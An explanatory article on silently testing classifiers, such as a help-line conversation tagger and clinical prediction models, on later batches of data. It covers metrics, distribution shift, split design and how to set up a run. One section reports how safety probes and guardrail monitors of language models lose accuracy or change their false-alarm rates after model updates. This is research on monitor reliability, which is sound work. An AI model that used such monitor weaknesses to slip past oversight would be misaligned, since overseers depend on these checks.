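# Silent testing of classifiers on later batches of data

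## What silent testing is, and the terms needed to follow it

Silent testing checks a trained classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, before anyone relies on it. The classifier runs on real data that arrived after its training period, and its output stays hidden from everyone whose actions or labels it could influence. For example, crisis responders at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian non-profit that supports young people by text message, tag each conversation when it ends with one or more of 19 issues, such as Suicide, Grief or Bully. In *FAIIR*, Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier that assigns tags from the same list. They ran it on eight months of conversations newer than its training data and compared its tags with those the responders had chosen without it.

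Hiding the classifier's output prevents people from acting on a wrong tag and keeps the responders' tags independent. A responder who finds "Suicide" already ticked on the screen may leave it ticked, and agreement between the responder and the classifier would then partly measure the classifier's influence. The same can happen when people label conversations specially for a test. Obadinma and colleagues had some responders tag a set of conversations with the classifier's suggestions in view (an open review) and others tag the same set without them (a blind review).

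A silent test can be run live or afterwards. In a live silent run, the classifier scores data as they arrive, inside the working system. In a replay, it scores stored data from a later period.

Medicine has the best-documented tests of this kind but no settled name for them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that terminology varied widely across 75 studies. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) give the closest thing to a standard definition in *CANAIRI*, a *Nature Medicine* commentary that introduces an international consortium formed to write guidance for such tests. They define a silent trial, which they also call a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation, as connecting an AI tool to the working systems it is meant for, "without affecting patient care". On its web page, the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, the consortium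 specifies "live or near-live data" and prefers the term translational trial, for a wider exercise that also covers staff, law and cost. Read strictly, the definition excludes replaying old records. Shadow mode and shadow deployment, the usual terms in software, mean much the same as a live silent run.

### Scores, thresholds and a table of counts

A classifier like FAIIR, which has 19 classes, gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The conversation gets a class's tag if its score for that class is at or above a set threshold. FAIIR's main threshold was 0.25. Lowering a threshold catches more of the conversations that deserve the tag but also adds more false alarms.

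Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 conversations for the tag Suicide, and suppose someone knows the right answer for each. The counts here are invented.

| | About suicide | Not about suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score at or above threshold) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to the class, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, rightly or not, here 170 out of 1,000, or 17%. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the class, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of items in the class that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Medical papers usually use "sensitivity" for recall and "positive predictive value" for precision.

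F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.59 for the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by doing well on only one. For example, a classifier that flagged all 1,000 conversations would have perfect recall and 10% precision. Its F1 would be 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two values is 0.55.

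Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure when a class is rare. The classifier in the table is right 890 times out of 1,000, but one that never flagged anything would be right 900 times. Obadinma and colleagues make the same point about their 19 tags because, in any given conversation, most do not apply.

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUC is the chance that a random item in the class scores higher than a random item outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 100 conversations about suicide and 900 other conversations in the table form 90,000 such pairs. In 80 × 810 of them, or 72%, the conversation about suicide is above the threshold and the other is below it, so the order is right. In 20 × 90 of them, or 2%, the positions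 are reversed, so the order is wrong. The order in the remaining 26% depends on the exact scores. The AUC could be anywhere between 0.72 and 0.98, so two classifiers with identical tables can rank conversations differently.

People often read a score as a probability. Calibration is how closely scores read this way match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the conversations that score about 0.3 should concern suicide. A cruder check compares the average score with the overall fraction of conversations about suicide. If the 1,000 scores average 0.15, they imply 150 such conversations, but the table has 100. AUC does not measure this kind of error. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the classifier would flag fewer conversations if the threshold stayed at 0.25.

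### Three ways the data can change

Write x for an item, such as the text of a conversation, and y for its correct label. P(x, y) is the joint distribution: how often each combination of text and label occurs. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, also known as distribution shift, as any change in that joint distribution between the old data and the new. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

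P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y),

and the standard kinds of shift, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets them out, come from changing one factor while its partner stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. On a help line, a wildfire or a new piece of slang would cause this kind of shift. A person would still label each conversation by the same standard, but a classifier can become less accurate because it only approximates P(y|x), and it does so best for the kinds of text that were common in its training data.

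In prior probability shift, which some authors call label shift, the prevalence P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays. Suppose the next 1,000 conversations include only 50 about suicide, but those 50 read like the earlier 100, and the other 950 read like the earlier 900. The classifier still flags 80% of the first group, which is 40 conversations, and 10% of the second, which is 95. Recall stays at 80%. Precision drops from 47% to 30% (40 out of 135), although nothing about the classifier is different. In general,

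precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of items outside the class that the classifier flags. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe a medical version. Developers can test a model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms only on patients who also had an echocardiogram, the more expensive scan that settles the diagnosis. Its precision there need not carry over to everyone who has an electrocardiogram, because the disease is not equally common in the two groups.

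A change in prevalence alone also does not alter AUC, because AUC compares items across the two classes regardless of how many are in each. It does make calibrated scores inaccurate. By Bayes' theorem, a well-calibrated score of 0.25 at 10% prevalence should become about 0.14 when prevalence falls to 5%.

In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes, so P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, Kids Help Phone has separate tags for suicide and for self-injury without intent to die. If it told responders to use the Suicide tag for both, the same text about self-injury would need a different label than before, and outputs that had been correct would become misses. *Shift Happens* rates this kind of shift as hard to adapt to, because the relation between text and label has changed in an unknown way. It is also hard to notice, because the incoming text and the classifier's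 scores look the same as before, so it can be detected only with new labels.

Real changes in data seldom fit only one definition. If exam season brings more messages about school, P(x) changes, and the share of conversations that deserve the tag Anxiety/Stress probably rises, so P(y) changes too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a single change can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift, and resolves the ambiguity by requiring covariate shift to change P(x|y) as well. The categories are still useful for working out why a number fell.

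### Random splits, splits by date and later batches

Before any silent test, developers normally hold back part of their data as a retrospective test set. They usually choose it at random. For example, they might shuffle five years of conversations and set a fifth aside. Every month then supplies both training and test items, so a change over those years affects both sets. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a *BMJ* guide, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) reject the common view that random splitting is a methodological strength. They also object to calling the two sets independent, since both come from the same source.

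A random split also leaves items in the training data that closely resemble the test items. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, using readings taken every second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Nearly every test reading had neighbours from the adjacent seconds in the training set, so the models only had to fill small gaps. Across ten random splits, every model did about as well on test data as on training data. The researchers then trained the models on the earliest 80% of the records and tested them on the last 20%. Models built from many decision trees did far worse on the test data than on the training data, and the ranking of the two families of models reversed.

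Conversations can also be related because they involve the same young person or responder. The main FAIIR dataset holds 703,975 conversations from 340,512 young people, about two each, but doesn't link those from the same person. A random split therefore could not have kept each person's conversations on the same side. It would also leave individual responders' habits on both sides, since each responder accounts for almost 90 conversations on average.

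A split by date removes most of this overlap, but it does not always produce a worse result. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random splits with splits by date on three models that predict clicks on advertisements. AUC was about 0.014 higher on the random split than on the days just after training. With a second start date, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a classifier of newspaper articles reached an F1 of 77.1 on a split by date and 76.7 on a random split, though the two test sets contained different articles, which makes the comparison less reliable. Hate speech looks less stable. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which classifiers lost accuracy sharply on text written long before or after their training data. Any loss of performance over time therefore has to be measured case by case, which a random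 split cannot do.

A later batch is a harder test than a split by date. In a split by date, developers hold back the most recent months, but they already have those months when they choose the cleaning steps, the model and the threshold. The held-back data have also usually come through the same export as the rest. A later batch arrives after the developers have made those choices, through whatever system is running by then.

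*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random 20% of the original data but 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold. The patients had changed somewhat, but the main cause was a difference in file format. The original images were JPEG files, and the new set contained PNG files. Splitting the original data by date would very likely have missed this problem.

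Splitting existing data more cleverly does not seem to fully replace new data either. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) tested language models on several text tasks. On one task, BERT reduced error relative to a random baseline by 80% on a random split, but by only 45% on average over five new samples from the same domain. Even when the researchers made the splits deliberately difficult, one kind gave better results than new data on five of seven tasks, and a second, adversarial kind did so in four of seven cases.

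Collins and colleagues go further and advise against splitting data by date during development in most cases. They recommend building the model on all available data, then evaluating it on new data that represent the people it is meant for. Developers who follow this advice rely more on the later test. Collins and colleagues also warn that no test can establish a model as permanently valid, because performance varies with time and place.

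### Other tests, and two meanings of "deployed"

A retrospective test uses held-out data from the same period as the training data. Silent testing uses a later batch of data, and when it runs live it also tests the data feeds and the software around the classifier. Both check whether the classifier's output is right.

An A/B test measures whether the output helps. The operator randomly assigns users or staff to two versions of a service, lets people act on what each version shows them, and compares the results, such as how quickly responders reach a young person at risk. Silent testing cannot show whether the output helps. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, accept it as a way to establish local performance and estimate how many alerts staff would receive, but not as evidence that patients do better once staff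 act on the alerts. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent run also cannot directly establish workload or reporting time.

A partial release, or canary release, shows the output to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from a bad model but exposes those users to its mistakes. Monitoring after launch tracks a classifier whose output everyone can see, so the output may be changing the outcomes and labels that the operator uses to judge the classifier.

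A model described as "deployed" may be running silently or already in live use. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital tool was "deployed in *shadow mode*", meaning it was installed and running, but radiologists and other clinicians could not see its findings. Elsewhere, the deployed model is the one already in use, and the silent test runs a candidate successor on the same inputs while users see only the live model's output. If responders see the live model's tags before choosing their own, their choices may lean towards that model, which can make a better successor look worse when it disagrees.

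## How conversations change over time and what that does to a classifier

Conversations with a help line or a chat assistant change because of events in the world, the people who write in and the way the service works. Seven sources of change are common, and they cause different kinds of distribution shift, so they don't all show up in the same measurements.

### Seven sources of change

New events bring new topics. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) studied a year of questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They list five questions from May 2025 that drew many readers and that an older language model predicted badly. All five concern recent AI tools, such as Claude Code and Ollama. This is mainly covariate shift, because the text changes while the labelling rule stays the same. An event can also add prior probability shift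 by making a problem more common. For example, if a local school closes, more young people may write about anxiety.

Slang can cause two kinds of shift. A new word for an old idea causes covariate shift. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one used an established term and the other used a recent coinage with the same meaning. Six models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of pairs. The coinages dated from 2020 to 2023, and some models' training data included text from those years, so words coined after training could well cause more errors. An old word with a new meaning causes concept shift. "Gammon" used to mean ham and became a British political insult, so a sentence that was once harmless may now need a different label.

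A change in the mix of users can change both the text and the prevalence. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* tested models that use a referral letter or form to predict what child psychiatrists in a hospital will decide to do. The later group of patients came from a different mix of departments, and the share who received follow-up had changed. A help line would see both kinds of change if a campaign in primary schools brought in younger children.

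Changes to the product or the intake form alter the data even if the same people write in. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after launch, classes such changes separately as workflow-induced drift and looks for them in operating figures such as missing inputs and delays. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, give a large example from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that widened the range of sites it collects in 2017. The number of distinct sites doubled that year in one text collection drawn from the archive and tripled in two others, though the web itself had not changed that much. On a help line, a new opening question would put topic words into every conversation, which is covariate shift. If a field for the texter's age began to hold the age of the person they were worried about, the same entry would mean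 something different, which is concept shift.

New labelling rules cause concept shift directly. The preprint server arXiv now files numerical analysis papers under a mathematics code, but Thomas and colleagues used an older dataset that has them under computer science. They restored three such codes to keep the labels consistent.

New staff can have a similar effect without any new rule if they apply tags more freely than their predecessors did. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* measured an extreme case of changed staffing, with models that used operating figures instead of text to predict which callers would hang up before an agent answered. After the centre adjusted its staffing and consolidated its agents' skills, models trained on basic data from before the change had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38, so they mostly ranked callers in the wrong order. Models trained on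 data from after the change reached 0.72 to 0.77. Adding more operating figures to one of the older models raised its AUC to 0.715, which suggests that part of the problem was missing information.

The last source of change is a new model behind a chat service. The model writes about half of every conversation, so replacing it changes the text even if users write as before. If the new model refuses more requests, the prevalence of harmful replies also changes. OpenAI found, in tests on production traffic covered later, that results can also vary within a single deployment.

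Sometimes the updated model is itself the classifier, and its decisions can then change even if the data doesn't. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) had Google's Gemini classify 12 mathematics tasks before and after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It got seven right each time, but three answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Although twelve tasks are too few to establish a rate, and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes, individual decisions can change even when the total score stays the same.

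### What a fall in prevalence does to precision

The earlier formula, rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)), shows how prior probability shift changes precision. Out of N conversations with prevalence π, a classifier with recall r and false positive rate f raises rπN correct flags and f(1 − π)N false alarms. Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, so N cancels.

Suppose recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 2%. If prevalence falls from 5% to 2%, 10,000 conversations give these results:

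| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the class | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 190 | 196 |
| Flag rate | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 68% | 45% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the classifier has fewer conversations to catch, so staff now receive more false alarms than correct flags. Recall and AUC stay the same.

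The ratio of correct flags to false alarms shows how strongly precision depends on prevalence:

correct flags / false alarms = (r / f) × π / (1 − π).

Here r / f is 40. At 5% prevalence the classifier makes 40 × 5/95, or about 2.1, correct flags for each false alarm, and at 2% it makes about 0.8. Restoring precision to 68% at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.8%. This assumes that r and f stay fixed, as they do in pure prior probability shift. An operator who knows the new prevalence can also correct the scores for it, using a method described in a later section.

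### How much accuracy text classifiers lose

F1 depends on precision, so a fall in F1 over the years may come from a change in prevalence rather than in language. This makes one of the main recent measurements harder to interpret. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran their 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best results overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its F1 on the other posts stayed at about 0.74. Most of the models got worse on hateful posts and better on the rest. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older word associations.

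The falling share of hateful posts probably explains much of this pattern. FLAN-T5-small never correctly flagged a hateful post, so its F1 on non-hateful posts depends almost entirely on how common they were. That F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample and about 30% of the 2022 sample. With those shares, GPT-4o's published F1 values imply a recall of about 80% in both years and a false positive rate that rose from roughly 30% to 36%. GPT-4o therefore got worse, but by much less than its F1 on hateful posts suggests.

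A change in prevalence alone can't explain a fall in AUC. Fono and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of Stack Exchange questions to predict whether a question would be among the most or least viewed. Over the next 52 weeks, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. When they retrained it every 13 weeks on all the data so far, AUC mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. A tag such as Suicide should be more stable than this study's popularity label, because what readers want to look at probably changes faster than what a text is about.

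Classifying texts by topic can be very stable. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models to sort arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. They trained each model on all papers up to a cutoff, tested it on every later period, and repeated this with many cutoffs. The main model families had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 on papers from the period in which training ended. Their AUC fell by only about 0.03 on average on later papers, though two pretrained models lost 0.065 and 0.073. Predicting star ratings from Amazon review text was less stable, with the mean squared error of one family of models rising from roughly 0.70 to 0.82.

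Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that a paper's topic is easy to recover from general features of the text, while a rating depends on details of wording that go out of date. Their design also makes the losses look smaller, because the main families of classifiers all used text representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier whose labelled papers ended in 2005 therefore still benefited from text written years later. A help line's classifier can't learn next year's slang in advance this way.

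Performance can also drop in live silent runs. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. In a three-month silent run on 884 notes in 2025, its overall F1 was 0.76. The system performed worse than in retrospective tests, which the researchers attribute to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

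### How well old test results predict later performance

When performance changes over time, a test result is in effect a forecast, and Thomas and colleagues measured how quickly such forecasts go out of date. They used 12 datasets in which each item had a date, ranging from 4,067 biomedical questions to about 2 million titles of arXiv papers. Several of the tasks were to classify items such as patents or software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 open models, six of them also in a step-by-step reasoning mode, for a total of 19 versions. The models stayed the same throughout, so any change in a model's score came from the data.

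The researchers scored every version separately for each year and, on ten of the datasets, for each month. They then used the score from an earlier period to predict the score for a later one and recorded the error. Errors grew steadily with the age of the earlier score, and the largest errors grew most. For monthly scores, the error at the 90th percentile was 2.5 percentage points higher when the score was 48 months old than when it was one month old. Scores did not consistently rise or fall over time. In a separate test, two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent scientific citations but better on more recent news questions.

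They then compared several ways of predicting the next period's score. The baseline was the usual practice of pooling all past data. The alternatives were using only the latest period, averaging past scores with more weight on recent ones (exponential smoothing), and forecasting with Chronos-2, a pretrained model. They repeated the monthly comparison on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with published results for 28 models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

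| Prediction based on | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month* | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

*Ten of the 12 datasets had usable monthly dates.

Using only the latest year reduced the error by 35%, but that is only about one percentage point. Using recent data reduced it by seven points on LiveCodeBench, possibly because the older problems were in the models' training data. But using the latest month still reduced the error by 39% when Thomas and colleagues included only problems published after each model's training data ended.

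In the monthly results for the main datasets, smoothing did better than using the latest month alone, probably because a single month is a smaller sample and its score is noisier. An operator with few labels per month has the same reason to combine several recent months.

Recent results also helped in choosing between models, except when the data was monthly. With yearly data, the methods that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available model. In one dataset, pooling all past results selected Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them. With monthly data, relying on the latest month led to worse choices than pooling did. It predicted scores more accurately, but mostly by removing errors that all the models shared, such as those caused by an unusually hard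 month, and those errors don't affect which model is best.

Recent training data also helped. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of labelled examples. Taking all the examples from the latest year, instead of from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 points on average. Older data can still be worth keeping. In *ParsHate* (2026), a study of hate speech in Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, training on every year gave steadier results than training on 2020 to early 2023. However, the model trained on every year had seen tweets from each year in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would do on future tweets.

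The forecasting study used general-purpose models and no help-line conversations, so the size of its errors may not carry over to a service's own classifier. Its finding that old results predict less well than recent ones is more likely to carry over, because it held across very different tasks.

### When the model underneath a classifier changes

Some safety classifiers work from embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model produces from text. When the operator updates the language model, the same text produces different numbers, so the classifier's inputs change even if the conversations don't.

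Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two small Qwen models. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the comments to detect toxicity, then left it unchanged and added artificial noise to the embeddings of the test comments. Without noise, AUC was 0.85 to 0.90. It dropped by less than 5% at noise levels below 0.01, but at 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than chance.

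The classifier's average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the class it chose, fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. This happens because logistic regression computes a weighted sum whose sign determines the class and whose size determines the confidence. Random noise often flips the sum's sign without reducing its size. An operator who monitored only average confidence could therefore miss a complete failure.

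The disturbances were much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the embedding, but their formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, which means a turn of about 31°. They also report a collapse in a variant that adds the same small vector to every embedding, which is hard to reconcile with its formula because this should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged. They do warn that their disturbances may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real changes as unknown.

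Tests with real updates found much smaller drops in AUC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Compressing the model's weights to save memory (quantization) lowered the probes' AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057, and AUC fell below 0.70 in about 14% of those cases. The risk depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, 57% of probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 8% of probes that predict whether the model will refuse a request.

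A probe can still work after a large change in the embeddings. Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes trained on a base model could be reused on models derived from it, even though the internal representation had rotated.

A stable AUC does not guarantee a stable false positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts across 16 updates of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left it unchanged. In the 18 main comparisons, no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

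If 5% of prompts are harmful and the probe catches 80% of them, the calculated precision of the flags staff see falls from 81% to 22%. Even if the probe caught every harmful prompt after the update, precision would reach only 26%.

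## Setting up a silent run

### Freezing the classifier and setting a pass mark

The operator has to freeze the classifier before a silent run, which means keeping everything that turns an incoming conversation into a flag unchanged until the run ends. This includes the trained model, the preprocessing that cleans and cuts the text, any language model that supplies embeddings, and the thresholds. If someone changes one of these during the run, the results mix two classifiers and may not describe either one. Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but a change of file format was the main reason the kidney ultrasound model failed its silent test.

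The thresholds should come from data older than the test data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicts each day which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop a *C. difficile* bowel infection during their stay. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 2018–19 and kept it for the next two years. A threshold chosen on the test data would have made the results look better because it would have been fitted to that data. McCradden and colleagues list choosing thresholds as one use of a silent trial, but a threshold chosen that way must then be tested on another batch.

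Before the run starts, the operator also writes down the measures, the groups of users to report separately and the result that counts as a pass. For predictive models, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring how well the model ranks cases, its calibration, its error rates at the chosen threshold and the number of alerts it would produce. A help line might require at least 80% recall and 40% precision for the tag Suicide, no more than 40 flags a day, and recall no more than five points lower in any age group. These figures are invented. A real service would base its own on how many flags its staff can check and how much harm a missed case does.

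A team has to set the pass mark before seeing the silent results, because otherwise it can choose which models pass. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe software that connects researchers' models to the live record system at Stanford's hospital. They used it to run twelve models silently for five weeks, each predicting whether a laboratory test would give an abnormal result. Every model's AUC was lower than on the retrospective test set, by 0.01 to 0.08. A pass mark that allowed a loss of 0.06 would have failed four models, and one that allowed 0.04 would have failed seven. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to launch on the silent results instead of the retrospective ones.

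### Live run or replay

Replaying stored data takes less time and work than a live silent run. It needs no connection to the working system, and the operator can score months of data in hours and repeat the replay with another model. But the stored data may be more complete than what a classifier would have received at the time. Only a live run tests whether fields are missing, data arrive late or formats have changed.

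In the Stanford run, the model was triggered when a clinician clicked to order a laboratory test. The software then fetched the patient's current data, computed a prediction and stored it without displaying it. The models were trained on a research database several processing steps removed from those live records. Corbin and colleagues give three possible reasons for the lower AUC: the data had changed over time, some fields in the research database were not available at the moment of prediction, and the two systems' fields did not match exactly. Their results can't separate these causes, because the retrospective data ended in 2021 and the live data came from early 2023.

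Ötles and colleagues could separate the effect of time from that of the data feed because they scored the same 26,864 hospital stays twice. Their model first scored the patients live, from July 2020 to June 2021, and later scored the same stays using data extracted from the research database. The table also includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a score and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none). A lower Brier score is better.

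| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, stored data | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, replay | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live run | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The fall in AUC from the first row to the last splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The −0.005 is the effect of time, which made the task slightly easier, and the 0.016 is the effect of the live data feed. Both are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the method is more useful to other operators than the numbers are. Nearly all of the increase in the Brier score, by contrast, came from the passage of time. The Brier score was poor in every row. Predicting the overall infection rate of 0.7% for every patient would have produced a score of about 0.007, so nobody should have read this model's scores as probabilities.

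The live run and the replay had similar AUCs but differed in many ways. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days because of a fault in the admissions feed. The two scores differed by more than 0.5 in 46 stays, and in 41 of those the live system had missed many days. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, though only 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. To find which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the replay's values. Replacing patients' past medications alone raised AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 over the first half of the run.

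Some of these differences were faults that engineers could fix, such as two data feeds that processed the same hospital locations differently. Others came from the way hospitals keep records. Staff change the start and end dates of a medication as treatment changes, and the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. A replay uses the later version of the record, which can include information that nobody had at the time. Ötles and colleagues reduced this problem by using the medications that patients had received instead of those that doctors had ordered, because staff revise records of received medications less often.

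A help line's transcripts can leak information in the same way. A classifier scoring a live conversation has only the messages so far, but the stored transcript also contains the ending. If the responder called an ambulance, the ending reveals the answer. A fair replay has to cut each transcript at the point where the live classifier would have scored it and leave out any field that staff fill in later.

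The choice of conversations can leak information too. Corbin and colleagues warn that developers sometimes select their data by criteria that become known only after the prediction. For example, developers might leave out conversations in which the texter stopped replying after two messages. A live classifier can't skip those, because nobody knows yet which texters will stop.

An operator with the resources for both can start with a replay, which catches the most obvious failures with little effort, and do a live run only if the classifier passes. If performance drops further in the live run, replaying the same period afterwards shows whether the data feed caused the drop.

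### Choosing the time window

The window has to be long enough to collect the rarest cases that matter. For recall r measured on n true cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

If recall is about 80%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points with 50 cases, 5.5 points with 200 and 2.8 points with 800. A help line with 300 conversations a day and a tag that applies to 1% of them gets about three cases a day, so collecting 200 would take 67 days even if someone labels every conversation.

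The number of cases matters much more than the length of the run. Five weeks was enough at Stanford because abnormal results were common, making up 8% to 47% of each test's live results. The 95% confidence intervals for the live AUCs were only 0.01 to 0.04 wide. The Michigan run lasted almost a year but included only 188 infections, and its interval was 0.064 wide. Many researchers don't plan how many cases they need. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found sample size calculations in only 22% of 131 studies of commercial tools for eye images.

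Seasonal changes can make results from a short window misleading. Ötles and colleagues compared each month with the same month a year earlier, because *C. difficile* infections vary by season. Performance differed significantly only in March and May. Infections were easier to predict in March 2020 than in March 2021, probably because the hospital had reorganised its work at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Comparing the same months removes ordinary seasonal effects but not the effects of an unusual year.

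A help line for young people has a yearly cycle of terms, exams and holidays. A silent run lasting a full year would cover the cycle, but the classifier may be out of date by the time it is approved. An operator could instead choose a few months that include both term time and a holiday, and treat the result as evidence about those parts of the year only.

Some people will appear in both the training data and the test. A classifier may do better on them because it has learned how they write or what they usually write about. Leaving them out would make the test less realistic, since returning users are part of the service's normal traffic. It is better to keep them and report results for new and returning users separately. This requires an identifier that links a person's conversations without revealing who they are. The main FAIIR dataset lacked such an identifier.

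Repeat users within the window also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. If each person contributes m cases, the effective number of cases is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on two cases from the same person. With 200 cases, two per person and a correlation of 0.3, the sample carries about as much information as 154 independent cases.

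### Keeping records and hiding the output

For every prediction, the Stanford software stored the patient's identifier, the time, the inputs and the output. A separate program later looked up the laboratory result and added it to the record. The log should also include the versions of the model, the preprocessing and the thresholds. The review of eye-imaging studies found that only 27% reported the model's version, so readers of the others can't be sure which version produced the results.

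The log should include any conversations that the classifier failed to score, as well as those it didn't flag, which are needed to measure recall. It should keep the inputs exactly as the classifier received them, because the original record may change afterwards, as the medication dates did in Michigan.

Such a log is a second copy of very private conversations, with risk scores attached. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing identifying details as the data arrive, encrypting the rest, giving each person only the access their role requires, and keeping a tamper-evident record of who opened the data. In Michigan, the scores stayed on a secure server that only the researchers used.

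Users and frontline staff must not see the output because they may act on it and change the outcome. Liley (2024) gives the example of QRISK3, a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A doctor who sees a high score may prescribe statins, which lower the risk. If the patient then stays well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 people, 40 of whom would otherwise have had a crisis, and staff prevent half of those crises. The measured precision is 20%, although 40% of the flags were correct.

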